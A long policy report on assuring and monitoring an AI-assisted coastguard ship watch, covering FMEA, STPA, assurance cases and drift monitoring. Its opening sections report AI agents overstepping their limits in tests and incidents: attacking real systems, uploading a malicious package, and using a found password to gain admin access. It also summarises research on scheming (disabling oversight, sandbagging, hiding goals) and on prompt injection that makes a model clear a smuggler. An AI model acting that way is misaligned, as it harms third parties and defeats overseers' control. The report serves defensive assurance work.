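Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic restarted the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays. Three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. The 83 per cent figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would attack from a fresh start. Kumari also reports AISI's finding that the model often carried on after testers told it that the target was a real person with no part in the test, so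 an agency shouldn't rely on a warning to stop an agent.

Anthropic had found similar behaviour in its own tests. It reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software (SC Media, *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, 2026). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that 15 systems installed the package, including one belonging to a security company. The cyber safeguards were off, as in AISI's test, but Anthropic had not meant to allow internet access. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected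 them.

Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million of its transcripts and found four such incidents in all. In the fourth, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack. The model tried eight times to leave the task but couldn't, SC Media reports. It then attacked a stranger's machine and used a password it found in a file there to gain administrator access.

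None of these counts is an estimate of how often the ship watch's language model would overstep its limits. That model reads documents and has no instructions to break into anything. On a closed network, it also couldn't reach a public website. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

The incidents still matter to an agency with a closed network. Anthropic's tests show that such a network may turn out to be open. Even on a closed network, a model could misuse mail, databases and officers' accounts. For example, a model that has to name the tanker's owner but is refused access to the registry might find an officer's password on a shared drive it can search and log in with it, much as Opus 4.6 did.

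The coastguard can prevent much of this by limiting the model's tools. If the model can only read certain records and write text for an officer, it has no direct way to launch a patrol, however many times it tries. Any tool the coastguard adds increases what the model can do, even if the model is only authorised to make recommendations. The coastguard should also give the model an easy way to report that it can't complete a task.

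Monitoring alone is too slow for actions that nobody can undo. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first unrequested action. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also concluded in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after an incident "will not be enough".

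### Testing for deception before deployment

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed that US defence and intelligence agencies look for such behaviour during their ordinary trials. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) is mainly about scheming, in which a model pursues goals that people did not intend and hides its goals or abilities. Testers would check whether the model disables its oversight, copies its weights elsewhere, underperforms on purpose, sabotages a task, lies, secretly passes on information, gains access to a forbidden tool or games the measure used to score it.

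Agencies would first test the model in a controlled environment, then run operational trials. The trials would start with unclassified information and tasks where a mistake does little harm, and move gradually to more serious work. If the model behaved in a worrying way, agencies would return it to the controlled environment. They would decide before the trials which results they would accept, and could make a full contract conditional on those results. They would also run control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards hold when a model tries to get round them.

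Pistillo and Stix point out that a model may follow its developer's rules and still conflict with the aims of the government using it. In the ship watch, a model trained to protect privacy might leave the crew's personal details out of an assessment without telling the officer.

Pistillo and Stix concede that, to their knowledge, no evaluation can guarantee that a model will behave as intended. They compare their tests to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a fault, but it would misbehave about once every ten days if it assessed every alarm in the ship watch. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

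Tests may also overstate the risk, because a laboratory scenario can provoke behaviour that would never occur in use. In much of the research that Pistillo and Stix cite, experimenters gave the model a goal that conflicted with its users' goals and enough information about its situation to pursue that goal. Evidence that models scheme without being given such a goal was still preliminary in 2025. AISI's runs partly address this objection because nobody told those agents to deceive anyone, but the agents were working on a hacking challenge, which involves getting past obstacles.

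A bad result is therefore a good reason to withhold authority or investigate, but a clean result does little to justify granting more authority. Control evaluations are more useful for this decision because they don't require anyone to know what the model would do on its own. The coastguard could instruct the model to try any way it can to send a patrol without approval, then see whether the safeguards stop it, though the result would still depend on how hard the model tried.

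Operational trials can also reveal behaviour that short tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour of an earlier Mythos model appeared only when Anthropic used it internally under monitoring. The paper argues that staged deployment and repeated authorisation should matter more than tests before deployment.

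### The model as an insider

Security agencies have programmes for staff who might leak secrets or sabotage systems. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending them to AI models. The usual US definition of insider risk covers anyone with authorised access who may harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". If "anyone" can include software, a model with access to classified files fits this definition whether or not it has intentions. But most existing policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models.

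Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if testing and monitoring fail. They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a contrived test won't necessarily misbehave in use. But the proposal doesn't depend on the laboratory results, because agencies limit and monitor human staff's access without first showing that they are disloyal.

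The risk from a model differs from the risk posed by people, so calling the two "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. The threat of prison deters some employees but can't be expected to deter a model. One employee's bad judgement affects that employee's work, whereas a fault in a model affects every copy. A model is also easier to study, because testers can replay its decisions from the same starting point, as Anthropic did. An agency should use the access limits and monitoring from its insider programme, but it can't rely on the parts that depend on interviews or deterrence.

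### The October 2026 practices for incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for "SI control incidents" (SI is the government's new term for AI). According to the National Law Review (2026), such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

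Operators should give agents only the access they need and assume that agents will find gaps in the controls. They should keep monitors out of the agents' reach and place decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. If an agent exceeds its permissions, they should shut it down automatically, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials it obtained and preserve the evidence. Before restarting, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. They should then tell the people affected and, where the law requires it, the government.

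According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. It therefore fits AISI's test better than a coastguard, although the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. The NSA (2026) notes that incidents can occur during deployment and considers the practices particularly important for those who protect national security systems.

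An action caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor counts as instructed, so it doesn't by itself make an event a control incident. This exclusion is awkward for an agency. If the ship watch's model sends a strange message to a port, the officer won't know at first whether instructions hidden in a smuggler's document caused this. The coastguard needs one procedure that stops the model in either case, before the cause is known. An executive of the security company Mitiga criticises the exclusion in TechRadar and adds that the monitoring practice omits the accounts and access tokens through which deployed agents act. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is relevant to any agency whose model can log in to other systems.

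Stopping an agent can also be harder than disconnecting a computer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop discussed how an agent with access to several services might keep acting after its operators isolated one machine. Other participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If the coastguard ever lets its model order drones or patrols, it should be able to revoke all the model's access with one command, and should rehearse doing so while the ship watch is running.

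## How are possible failures turned into a case for or against deployment?

An agency can work through how each part of its system might fail, and how parts that work correctly might still combine to cause harm. It can then set out the evidence about those failures in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. The result is seldom a plain yes or no, because a claim the evidence doesn't support often rules out one use of the system but not others.

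### Listing how each part can fail

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and write down how each part could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. The method predates today's AI, and *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a US military handbook on it from 1980. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual steps, in which engineers list what the system has to do, find the ways each part could fail to do it, trace the causes, and work out the effects on that part and on the whole system. They then score each failure and propose remedies.

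*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI. It covers faults in organisations as well as in models, because an unclear rule about whom to alert can mean that nobody catches a technical failure. A table for the hypothetical ship watch might look like this.

| Part | How it fails | Effect | How the coastguard would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder feed | A ship broadcasts a false position | The track looks normal, so the detector doesn't flag it | Satellite radar shows no ship at that position |
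| Satellite reception | Messages go missing in crowded waters | A harmless ship seems to fall silent, and the detector flags it | Many ships in one area fall silent at once |
| Track preparation | Software cuts a track in two at a long gap | The silence disappears from the data | A test track with a known gap raises no alarm |
| Time-series model | The forecast adapts to a ship that stays slow | Later scores fall to nearly zero | A detector with a fixed model of normal traffic still gives a high score |
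| Document search | It returns the record of another ship with the same name | The assessment names the wrong owner | The registration number doesn't match the ship's |
| Language model | It follows an instruction hidden in a shipping document | It clears a smuggler | A second run without the document gives a much higher probability |
| Alarm queue | Alarms arrive faster than officers can read them | A real alarm goes unread | The number of alarms opened falls behind the number raised |
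| Officer | An officer dismisses a real alarm late in a shift | No patrol goes out | Officers miss more seeded test cases late in the shift |

Several of these failures have occurred in research. Park and colleagues' software cut ship tracks at long gaps. In Uray and colleagues' water-plant test, forecasts adapted to the anomalies. Hidden instructions worked on every model in the Gray Swan competition.

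The last column deserves an official's closest attention because many of its entries describe work that somebody has to do. For example, comparing two runs can reveal a hidden instruction only if the coastguard pays for the second run.

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Engineers usually rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detectability (D), with a high D for failures that are hard to detect. They multiply the three and deal with the highest products first:

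risk priority number = S × O × D

Suppose lost satellite messages cause pointless ten-minute checks. This failure scores 2 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 5 for detectability, which multiply to 90. A hidden instruction that makes the model clear a dangerous ship scores 10, 2 and 4, which multiply to 80. A coastguard that ranks failures by these totals would fix the satellite messages first.

That order could be badly wrong. Suppose each extra point for occurrence means that a failure happens twice as often, and each extra point for detectability means that it is twice as likely to go unnoticed. The lost messages are then 128 times as common as the hidden instruction and twice as likely to go unnoticed, which makes them 256 times as likely to do harm. But if a missed threat is as bad as 1,000 wasted checks, the hidden instruction does about four times as much harm overall.

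Multiplying the scores is misleading because they are only ranks. A score of 8 is higher than a score of 2, but it doesn't necessarily represent four times as much of what is being scored. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies the method to radiotherapy, acknowledges that its scores are ranks assigned by experts rather than measured risks.

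Likelihood scores are especially unreliable for attacks. A worn bearing fails at a fairly steady rate, but a smuggler who finds that a hidden instruction works will use it on every voyage, so an occurrence score of 2 could become 9 within weeks. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) multiplies likelihood by impact to rank attacks on a medical system that uses a language model.

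The coastguard can avoid most of this by first sorting failures by severity. For the severe ones, it should replace the scores with rates measured in tests where possible, such as the share of seeded threats that officers miss.

### When two checks fail together

An FMEA table can also make a system look safer than it is, because it treats each part separately. Suppose the coastguard adds a second language model, and the system clears a ship only if both models clear it. Each model wrongly clears 10 per cent of the real threats it receives. If their errors are independent, both will clear only 1 per cent of those threats.

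Their errors may not be independent. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Let q be the share of threats that each model misses, and β the share of those misses that come from a shared cause. A standard approximation is:

share missed by both = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The detector forwards nine threats a day. If the two models' misses have no shared causes, both models would miss the same threat about once every 11 days. If half the misses have a shared cause, both would miss the same 5.25 per cent of threats, or about one every two days. If all the misses are shared, the second model would catch none of the threats that the first one misses.

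A second check that uses the same model with a different prompt may miss nearly the same threats as the first, since one hidden instruction or one gap in the training data can mislead both. An officer who reads only the first model's summary is not an independent check either. The coastguard can measure the overlap by giving both checks the same planted threats. If each misses 20 out of 200, they would share about two misses by chance. If they share ten, about half of their misses have a common cause.

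*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that something independent of the model should enforce the model's limits. For example, ordinary software could enforce the earlier precaution against prompt injection by refusing to clear any ship without a radar image on file.

### Unsafe actions when every part works

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for harm that can occur even if no part has failed. As *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains, analysts start with the people affected and what those people value. From this, they derive the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy.

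The analysts also draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, they consider whether harm could follow if someone doesn't take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. In the ship watch, this could reveal two unsafe actions:

- The language model clears a tanker before the radar image arrives. It has judged the available documents correctly, and the satellite delivers the image on schedule, but no officer looks at the image because the file is already closed. The constraint is that the system may not clear a ship while an image is on order.
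- The duty officer raises the alarm threshold on a busy night, as the procedure allows when the queue is too long for the shift. But a smuggler has created the queue by sending out 200 fishing boats, and his own ship now scores below the threshold. The constraint is that officers may not raise the threshold until they have checked what caused the surge.

FMEA could easily miss both, because no part has failed. STPA's drawback is that it requires a lot of labour and expertise, so its main users are in fields such as aviation, where failures can kill.

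### What published analyses found and missed

Researchers have begun to apply both methods to language models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an advanced AI system and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius suggests using STPA alongside tests of what models can do.

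*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, two documents attributed to different versions of the model without any warning, and a tampered description that steers the analysis. Mixed versions matter for the ship watch too, because if the log doesn't show which version cleared a ship, the coastguard can't tell whether its test results apply to that decision.

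Doshi and colleagues went further and turned the hazards into rules that software can enforce. In their example, a calendar assistant moves a meeting to make room for a medical appointment, then emails the user's colleagues and reveals what the appointment is for. One of their rules bans sending private details to people who are not attending the event. They tested the rules on a mathematical model of the assistant, using a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but found none with them, and the rules still let the assistant reschedule meetings.

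This guarantee applies to the mathematical model, not to a running assistant. It also requires that someone has correctly labelled what is private. In the ship watch, the same approach could guarantee that the system never clears a ship before the radar image arrives, but not that the language model interprets the image correctly.

In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted FMECA, a variant of FMEA, to clinical text written by language models. The added C stands for criticality. FMECA ranks failures, usually by severity and probability (*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025).

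Other papers with similar titles use language models to carry out an FMEA of something else, so they are not evidence that FMEA finds the failures of language models. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues had specialists use four models to suggest failures in a radiotherapy planning system. A review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), reports that models used this way score severity, occurrence and detectability inconsistently.

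A list of hazards also depends on who draws it up. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) identifies an open problem in this kind of work: how developers set, approve and revise safety requirements, and whether those requirements cover everyone affected. Coastguard officers analysing the ship watch would list missed smugglers as a loss, but they might not think of the wages an innocent crew loses during a boarding.

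### An assurance case for the ship watch

The assurance case starts with a top claim, which for the ship watch could be that the system finds at least half of all threats and shows an officer no more than about nine harmless ships a day. The claim holds only under stated operating conditions: the coastguard's own waters, the tested versions of both models, a working supply of radar images, enough officers to read every alarm that the language model passes on, and an officer's decision on every patrol.

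Five sub-claims support the top claim. The results in the table are invented, apart from those of the named studies.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the time-series model flags 90% of threats and 1% of harmless tracks | It flagged 27 of 30 confirmed threats; the coastguard measured false alarms on its own traffic, counting ships as well as tracks | Patrols had caught all 30, and smugglers who get away may look more ordinary |
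| Judgement: the language model passes on 90% of those threats and clears 99.1% of the false alarms | It assessed closed cases that were newer than its training data | The truth is known for few flagged ships, and those may be the easy ones |
| Attack: nothing an outsider writes can get a ship cleared | A red team that knew the defences failed to do it in three months | A better attacker may succeed, as Yin and colleagues' did where older ones had always failed |
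| Review: officers act on 80% of the threats they receive | They caught 48 of 60 seeded threats | They may follow a wrong assessment, as Bono's analysts often did |
| Monitoring: the coastguard will notice within a month if any of this stops being true | Testers secretly degraded the system, and staff noticed | Threats that get through leave no record |

A team that wants its system approved will tend to collect only favourable evidence. Writing down the strongest doubt about the system guards against this confirmation bias. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). Failure analyses such as FMEA and STPA are good sources of defeaters. The team then has to answer each defeater with evidence or tell the approving official that it remains unanswered.

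Evidence from medicine supports the doubt about review. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on 16 clinics in Kenya that used a language model in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records and found harmful advice from the model in 115. In 67 of those (58 per cent), the advice remained in the final record. The tool also helped, since in another 118 cases the clinicians' own first notes contained a risk that was gone from the final version.

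The top claim could be wrong even if each sub-claim is roughly right. The rates for detection, judgement and review combine to give the 65 per cent detection rate calculated earlier. But the 95 per cent interval starts at 73 per cent for the detector and 68 per cent for the officers. If both rates were that low, the system's detection rate would be only 45 per cent. Both are unlikely to be that low by chance alone, but a shared cause could lower them together, for example if real smugglers look more ordinary than the test cases.

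Powell and Oswald quote other researchers' warning about this: "Statistical guarantees may not hold when systems are composed together". The coastguard should therefore also test the whole chain. If it sends 60 test threats through both models and the officers, and 39 lead to action, the 95 per cent interval for the proportion leading to action is roughly 52 to 77 per cent, which narrowly supports the claim.

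### When one sub-claim fails

If a new red team hides an instruction in a cargo document and the language model clears the ship, the sub-claim on attack fails, and therefore so does the top claim. The coastguard can still use the system if the model is no longer allowed to clear alarms and officers review all 1,009 alarms a day.

At the rates assumed earlier for human review, the system would then find 72 per cent of threats. The new top claim could still be that the system finds at least half of threats, but it could no longer include the limit of nine harmless ships a day, because officers would see about 1,000. Even the new claim would fail if the coastguard couldn't staff the review, since officers who read only half of the alarms would find 36 per cent of threats. The language model could keep translating registry entries, but officers would need to be able to see the originals, because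 a hidden instruction might also distort a translation.

Other failures would narrow the use in other ways. If the detector missed most smugglers in fishing boats, the claim could exclude fishing boats and patrols could watch them by other means. If the monitoring didn't work, the coastguard could approve a short trial instead of permanent use. But if the detector missed most smugglers of every kind, the coastguard would have no narrower use to approve.

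### The Turing Institute's system card

The ship watch's assurance case depends on facts that only its suppliers know. Powell and Oswald designed a form called a system card to collect them. Developers such as OpenAI publish documents under the same name, but Powell and Oswald found that these have too little structure for a reader to see what is missing.

The Turing card has six parts: a summary, the system's mission and legal basis, its supply chain, its performance and security, ethical considerations, and plans for monitoring and review. The agency completes the part on mission and law by itself. Elsewhere, the card asks for information that often has to come from suppliers:

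- who carried out each stage of development, with a contact at each organisation, ideally including someone with a security clearance;
- where the training data, hardware, computing power and models came from, and how they were combined;
- precision and detection rate at different thresholds, with the reasons for choosing those measures;
- how the system copes with unfamiliar inputs and how often incidents occur in use;
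- red-team reports, compliance with security standards and any security risks that remain.

Powell and Oswald based the Turing card on their interviews, a workshop with 11 industry representatives, and a comparison of three existing kinds of document. Developers already use model cards, short files describing a single model, but one official complained that people can "just write down an opinion" on them. Argument-based assurance links every claim to evidence, as the ship watch's case does, but the arguments take a lot of work to write and are hard for outsiders to follow. The Turing card keeps the fixed headings of a model card and adds a column for evidence.

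If a supplier can't or won't answer, the agency can use the contract to require disclosure. Clauses can give the agency the right to audit the supplier or to inspect trade secrets under controlled conditions. They can also require a record of where the data came from and a saved copy of the system whenever it causes harm. A lawyer told the researchers that "contract is king". If that fails too, the agency fills what gaps it can, perhaps with a site visit, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

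A supplier's refusal to disclose information matters more when testing can't make up for it. If the ship watch's supplier won't reveal its training data, the coastguard can still rule out contamination by testing on tracks recorded after the model was trained. But it can't rule out poisoned data by testing, because a backdoor may not show up in any test. Powell and Oswald leave open whether such a refusal should disqualify a supplier.

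Two limitations of Powell and Oswald's method, according to a British government case study, are that the card needs considerable staff and expertise and that it relies on suppliers' cooperation. Their shorter brief, *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (2024), adds that assurance can easily become a rubber stamp. Powell and Oswald treat the completed card as the assurance case, but it has no column for the strongest doubt about each piece of evidence. An agency would do better to collect the facts on the card and make the argument separately.

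### Have developers' terms displaced stricter thresholds?

An assurance case shows whether a system meets a threshold, but somebody has to choose the threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI developers have taken over this choice by redefining safety engineering terms.

Khlaaf and Myers West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. No legislature or international body has agreed on such limits for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers have set their own instead, citing an arms race with China as a reason for haste.

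Khlaaf and Myers West give several examples of terms whose meaning has changed. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings, but AI developers often use the word for whether a model follows human intentions or has dangerous abilities. A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a target set elsewhere, but Google DeepMind's framework uses one to set the target. General tests of a model's capabilities have also replaced tests for a particular use. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that familiar words will lead officials to approve military systems that older standards would reject.

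The opposing view is that general-purpose models need new methods. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that risk management is particularly hard for agents based on language models, because the models are unpredictable and their decisions build on one another. FMEA also starts from a list of what each part should do, and no complete list exists for a foundation model. An engineer would be unlikely to list in advance that an agent might invent supporters for its malicious code, as one did in AISI's tests. However, *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) applies FMEA and other established methods to systems built on language models.

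The ship watch partly supports both sides. Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate the older thresholds with safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when it is needed.

| Level | Highest failure rate allowed | Threats the system must catch without a miss to show this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
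| 4 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The ship watch misses 35 per cent of threats, so it doesn't reach even the lowest level, and a port should not rely on it to keep bombs out. A supplier could truthfully say that the language model had passed a red-team exercise and done well on capability tests, but an official would not learn from this how many bombs would get through. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that such statements can't replace a threshold.

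But a system that fails this standard can still be worth having. If officers working alone would find only 20 per cent of cigarette smugglers, finding 65 per cent is a large improvement. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a threshold for safety-critical systems, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to let a system fire a missile merely because it makes fewer mistakes than a crew, but a weaker reason to refuse a tool that helps officers choose which ships to check.

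They also give stronger evidence that developers' words have changed than that this change has led an agency to approve an unsafe system. They cite a Pentagon task force that tested foundation models by their general capabilities, and Israel's use of AI for targeting in Gaza. Both could be signs of haste, which can lead to poor testing whatever words developers use.

The ship watch needs both hazard analysis and testing. FMEA and STPA exposed the track cut in two and the ship cleared too early, and no general capability test would have found either. But they can't show how often a hidden instruction would work. Measuring that takes a red team that adapts to the defences. For actions that nobody can foresee, STPA can supply a constraint, such as barring the model from ordering patrols, and a control evaluation can test whether the constraint holds.

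Neither kind of method can determine how many missed bombs or wrongful boardings are acceptable. An elected government should decide that before testing begins, and the coastguard's engineers should explain to it the likely consequences of each choice. If the supplier proposes the threshold after seeing the results, it is likely to choose one that its model already meets.

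## What has to be watched once the system is in use?

Approval is based on tests of past cases, so an agency has to keep measuring the system's performance for as long as it runs. Most automatic monitors compare current data or alarms with earlier ones. They can show that something has changed, but not whether the system now misses more threats. To check that, the agency has to keep giving the system test cases with known answers. The agency also has to test each new version of the model before relying on it.

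### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example in the hypothetical ship watch | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The incoming data | A new satellite receiver picks up thousands of small boats that the old one missed | The detector has seldom seen such boats, and false alarms rise |
| The meaning of normal | A company lays a power cable under an old anchorage | Ships anchor there just as before, but some may now threaten the cable, and the detector still treats them as harmless |
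| The adversary's behaviour | Smugglers learn that silent ships attract patrols and leave their transponders on | The detector misses more of them, although traffic as a whole looks the same |
| The model | The supplier replaces the language model with a newer version | The earlier test results may no longer apply |

A distribution shift occurs when the data coming into a system in use differs from the data it was built or tested on. Retraining the detector on recent traffic will often fix this. Retraining doesn't help with the cable until somebody marks anchoring there as suspicious. It could also make the system worse at catching smugglers who have adapted, because the recent traffic includes those who got away as examples of harmless ships.

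The Cipher Brief adds that users change too. An officer who checked every registry entry in the first month may have stopped by the sixth.

### Why lost accuracy is hard to see

A patrol that boards a flagged ship soon learns whether the alarm was false, but if the system misses a smuggler, nobody records an error.

Suppose the detection rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent on 1 January, so the detector misses three threats a day instead of one. One missed threat in 30 comes to light six months later, through an arrest or a warehouse raid. Until July, the coastguard hears of about one missed threat a month, as before. By the end of August it has heard of six missed threats in two months instead of the usual two, which is enough to cause concern, but the fault has already let nearly 500 extra threats through.

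Banks have a similar problem with fraud. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies often wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. Some monitors avoid the wait by estimating accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives each of ten flagged ships a 30 per cent chance of smuggling, the monitor estimates that three are smugglers. But if smugglers change their methods, the model's probabilities may stay the same while its accuracy drops. The paper reports that such estimates then typically overstate the model's performance.

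*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how long a decline can go unnoticed. In the simulation, a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that work without confirmed outcomes gave a reliable signal. A monitor that received each outcome immediately raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When outcomes arrived months or years late, which the paper considers realistic for mental health, that monitor raised no alarm before the simulation ended. The paper advocates a rival method, and a simulation can't show how common such declines are.

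### Comparing the incoming data

A simple monitor sorts recent data into bands and compares the share in each band with the share in the data used for testing. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

In the test data, 20 per cent of ships travelled below 8 knots, 60 per cent between 8 and 16, and 20 per cent faster. This week the shares are 30, 50 and 20 per cent, which gives a population stability index (PSI) of 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a small change.

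A significance test would be far too sensitive here. With 100,000 tracks on each of two days, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would report a difference if the share of ships below some speed changed by about 0.6 percentage points. It would find a difference between almost any Sunday and the Monday after it. The coastguard therefore has to decide how large a change matters.

Comparing data is good for finding a broken receiver or a new type of traffic. It is almost useless for detecting changes in smugglers' behaviour, because even if all ten of a day's threats acted differently, no band's share could move by more than 0.01 percentage points. It would also miss the new cable, since the ships above it move as before. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes such measures as only weakly correlated with actual losses in performance.

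Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models to separate harmful shifts in the data from harmless ones. They report few false alarms on harmless shifts and tested the method on hospital data as well as standard benchmarks. In the ship watch, growing disagreement between the foundation model and a simpler detector could be a useful warning, but it would not reveal a kind of smuggler that both miss.

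### Charting the number of alarms

The detector raises about 1,009 alarms a day. If the counts vary only by chance, their standard deviation is about 32, so a rise of 50 on a single day is hard to tell from luck. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small rises that persist:

today's total = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's total + today's alarms − 1,009 − 25)

The allowance of 25 keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total. A chart that signals when the total passes 150 will take about a week on average to detect a lasting rise of 50 alarms a day. If variation were purely random, it would give a false signal less than once in 20 years. Storms and fishing seasons would make false signals much more frequent, so the expected number of alarms should vary with the season. A second chart can be used to detect falls.

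Neither chart would reveal a fall in the detection rate from 90 to 70 per cent, because real alarms would drop only from nine a day to seven, and total alarms from 1,009 to 1,007.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, point out two limits of classical CUSUM theory. It generally requires knowing how the data behave both before and after a change. It also controls only the average time until a false alarm, so a chart that runs long enough is certain to give one.

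### Betting that nothing has changed

A conformal test martingale can limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm. It uses conformal p-values, which are low for unusual observations, as with the slowing tanker's 0.004. If traffic hasn't changed, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The martingale places imaginary bets to test whether this is still true.

A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before each observation that its p-value will be low. In a version of the bet used by Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, the money changes like this:

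new wealth = old wealth × (1 − (p − 0.5))

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that his wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. The monitor raises an alarm if his wealth reaches that level. Suppose that after a receiver fault, the p-values alternate between 0.1 and 0.6. Every two observations then multiply his wealth by 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26, and it passes 100 within 40 observations.

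*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software library with several such martingales, explains how they differ from ordinary anomaly detection. A low p-value may come from a single unusual ship, while steady growth in a martingale's wealth indicates that the traffic has changed.

Many conformal martingales rank each new score among all the scores seen so far. After a change, the new scores join that pool and soon look ordinary, just as the tanker's slow speed did to the forecasting model. Comparing every score with a fixed store of older ones prevents this. But *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) proves that a store of fixed size limits how well any method that makes no assumptions about the data's distribution can detect a change. A coastguard should therefore store as much clean traffic as it can.

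The gambler also tends to lose money while he waits. Betting as above, he typically loses about 4 per cent per observation, so after 100 ordinary observations he has about 0.01 left. The receiver fault would then take about 80 observations to detect instead of 40. In practice the bets adapt to recent results, but late changes still take longer to detect. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the initial money among many gamblers who start at different times, so that one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. They tested the method on artificial data and on a standard set of corrupted photographs. When the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary observations, the method detected it two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales.

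These guarantees depend on observations being independent, or at least on their order not mattering. Ship tracks meet neither condition, because the same ferry returns every day and winter traffic differs from summer traffic. The coastguard therefore shouldn't expect the 1 per cent limit to hold at sea.

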